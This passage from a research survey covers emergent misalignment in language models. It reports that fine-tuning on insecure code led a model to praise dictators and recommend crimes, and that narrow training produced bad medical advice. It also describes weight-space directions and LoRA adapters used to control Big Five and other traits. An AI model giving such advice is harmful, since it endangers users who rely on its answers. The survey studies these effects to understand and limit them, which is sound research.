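In the most dramatic case, training a model to violate one agreed norm led it to violate others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course. The finding suggested that one broad direction from good to bad behaviour runs through many topics, and later work found similar directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice.

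*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the similarity between directions depends on the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice have a cosine similarity of 0.77, but for medical advice and insecure code, it is −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Changing only the format of the examples, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the effect of training by about half on average.

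Nadaf had Qwen 2.5 14B read identical answers under a reckless and a cautious persona, and found more in common, including for code. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but it also removed the narrow behaviour the model was meant to learn. Each topic also had four directions rather than one. Li and colleagues, by contrast, extracted their directions from models that had already become misaligned, so what models share before training may be broader than what a particular dataset changes.

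Training can also avoid the broad shift. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a training method that penalises changes in behaviour on other topics. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Without the penalty, training tends towards the general change, which *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found to be more stable and efficient. Transfer therefore shows which change is easiest for a model to learn, and the model may still be able to separate the values involved.

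### Adjusting traits through the weights

Developers can use this freedom to train for separation directly. *Persona Cartography* (2026) applies the idea to the Big Five personality traits, using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that someone can add to a finished model. The researchers trained one adapter to amplify each trait and one to suppress it, with instructions not to vary the other four. With W for the original weights and ΔW for an adapter's changes, two adapters combine as

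W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

where s₁ and s₂ set the strengths, and a negative value reverses an adapter's effect. Sun, Baek and Kim, in *Personality Vector*, had earlier built trait controls in a similar way, by subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other, but none changed that trait alone. Combining an adapter that suppresses conscientiousness with one that amplifies extraversion changed both traits by about as much as each adapter did alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. These results are better evidence for separate control than most steering results, but they cover only five personality traits, and the training instructions included keeping the traits separate.

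Some of the adapters' effects were unrelated to their traits. A control adapter, trained to leave all five traits alone, made the model apologise more often for mistakes it had not made, and the increase was almost as large as with the agreeableness adapter. The researchers also found a direction in weight space that separated all ten adapters from the original model. When they tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this direction, the adapters stopped expressing their traits. Removing what steering vectors have in common can cause a similar loss.

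Human traits may also be the wrong ones to train. In another experiment, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B fill in a 72-item questionnaire after each of 2,500 simulated conversations. A factor analysis of the answers gave four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. The researchers then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it. The first worked, the second was weaker and less selective, and both reduced epistemic caution. If caution simply followed initiative, the two adapters should have moved caution in opposite directions, so at least some of the drop probably came from the training procedure.
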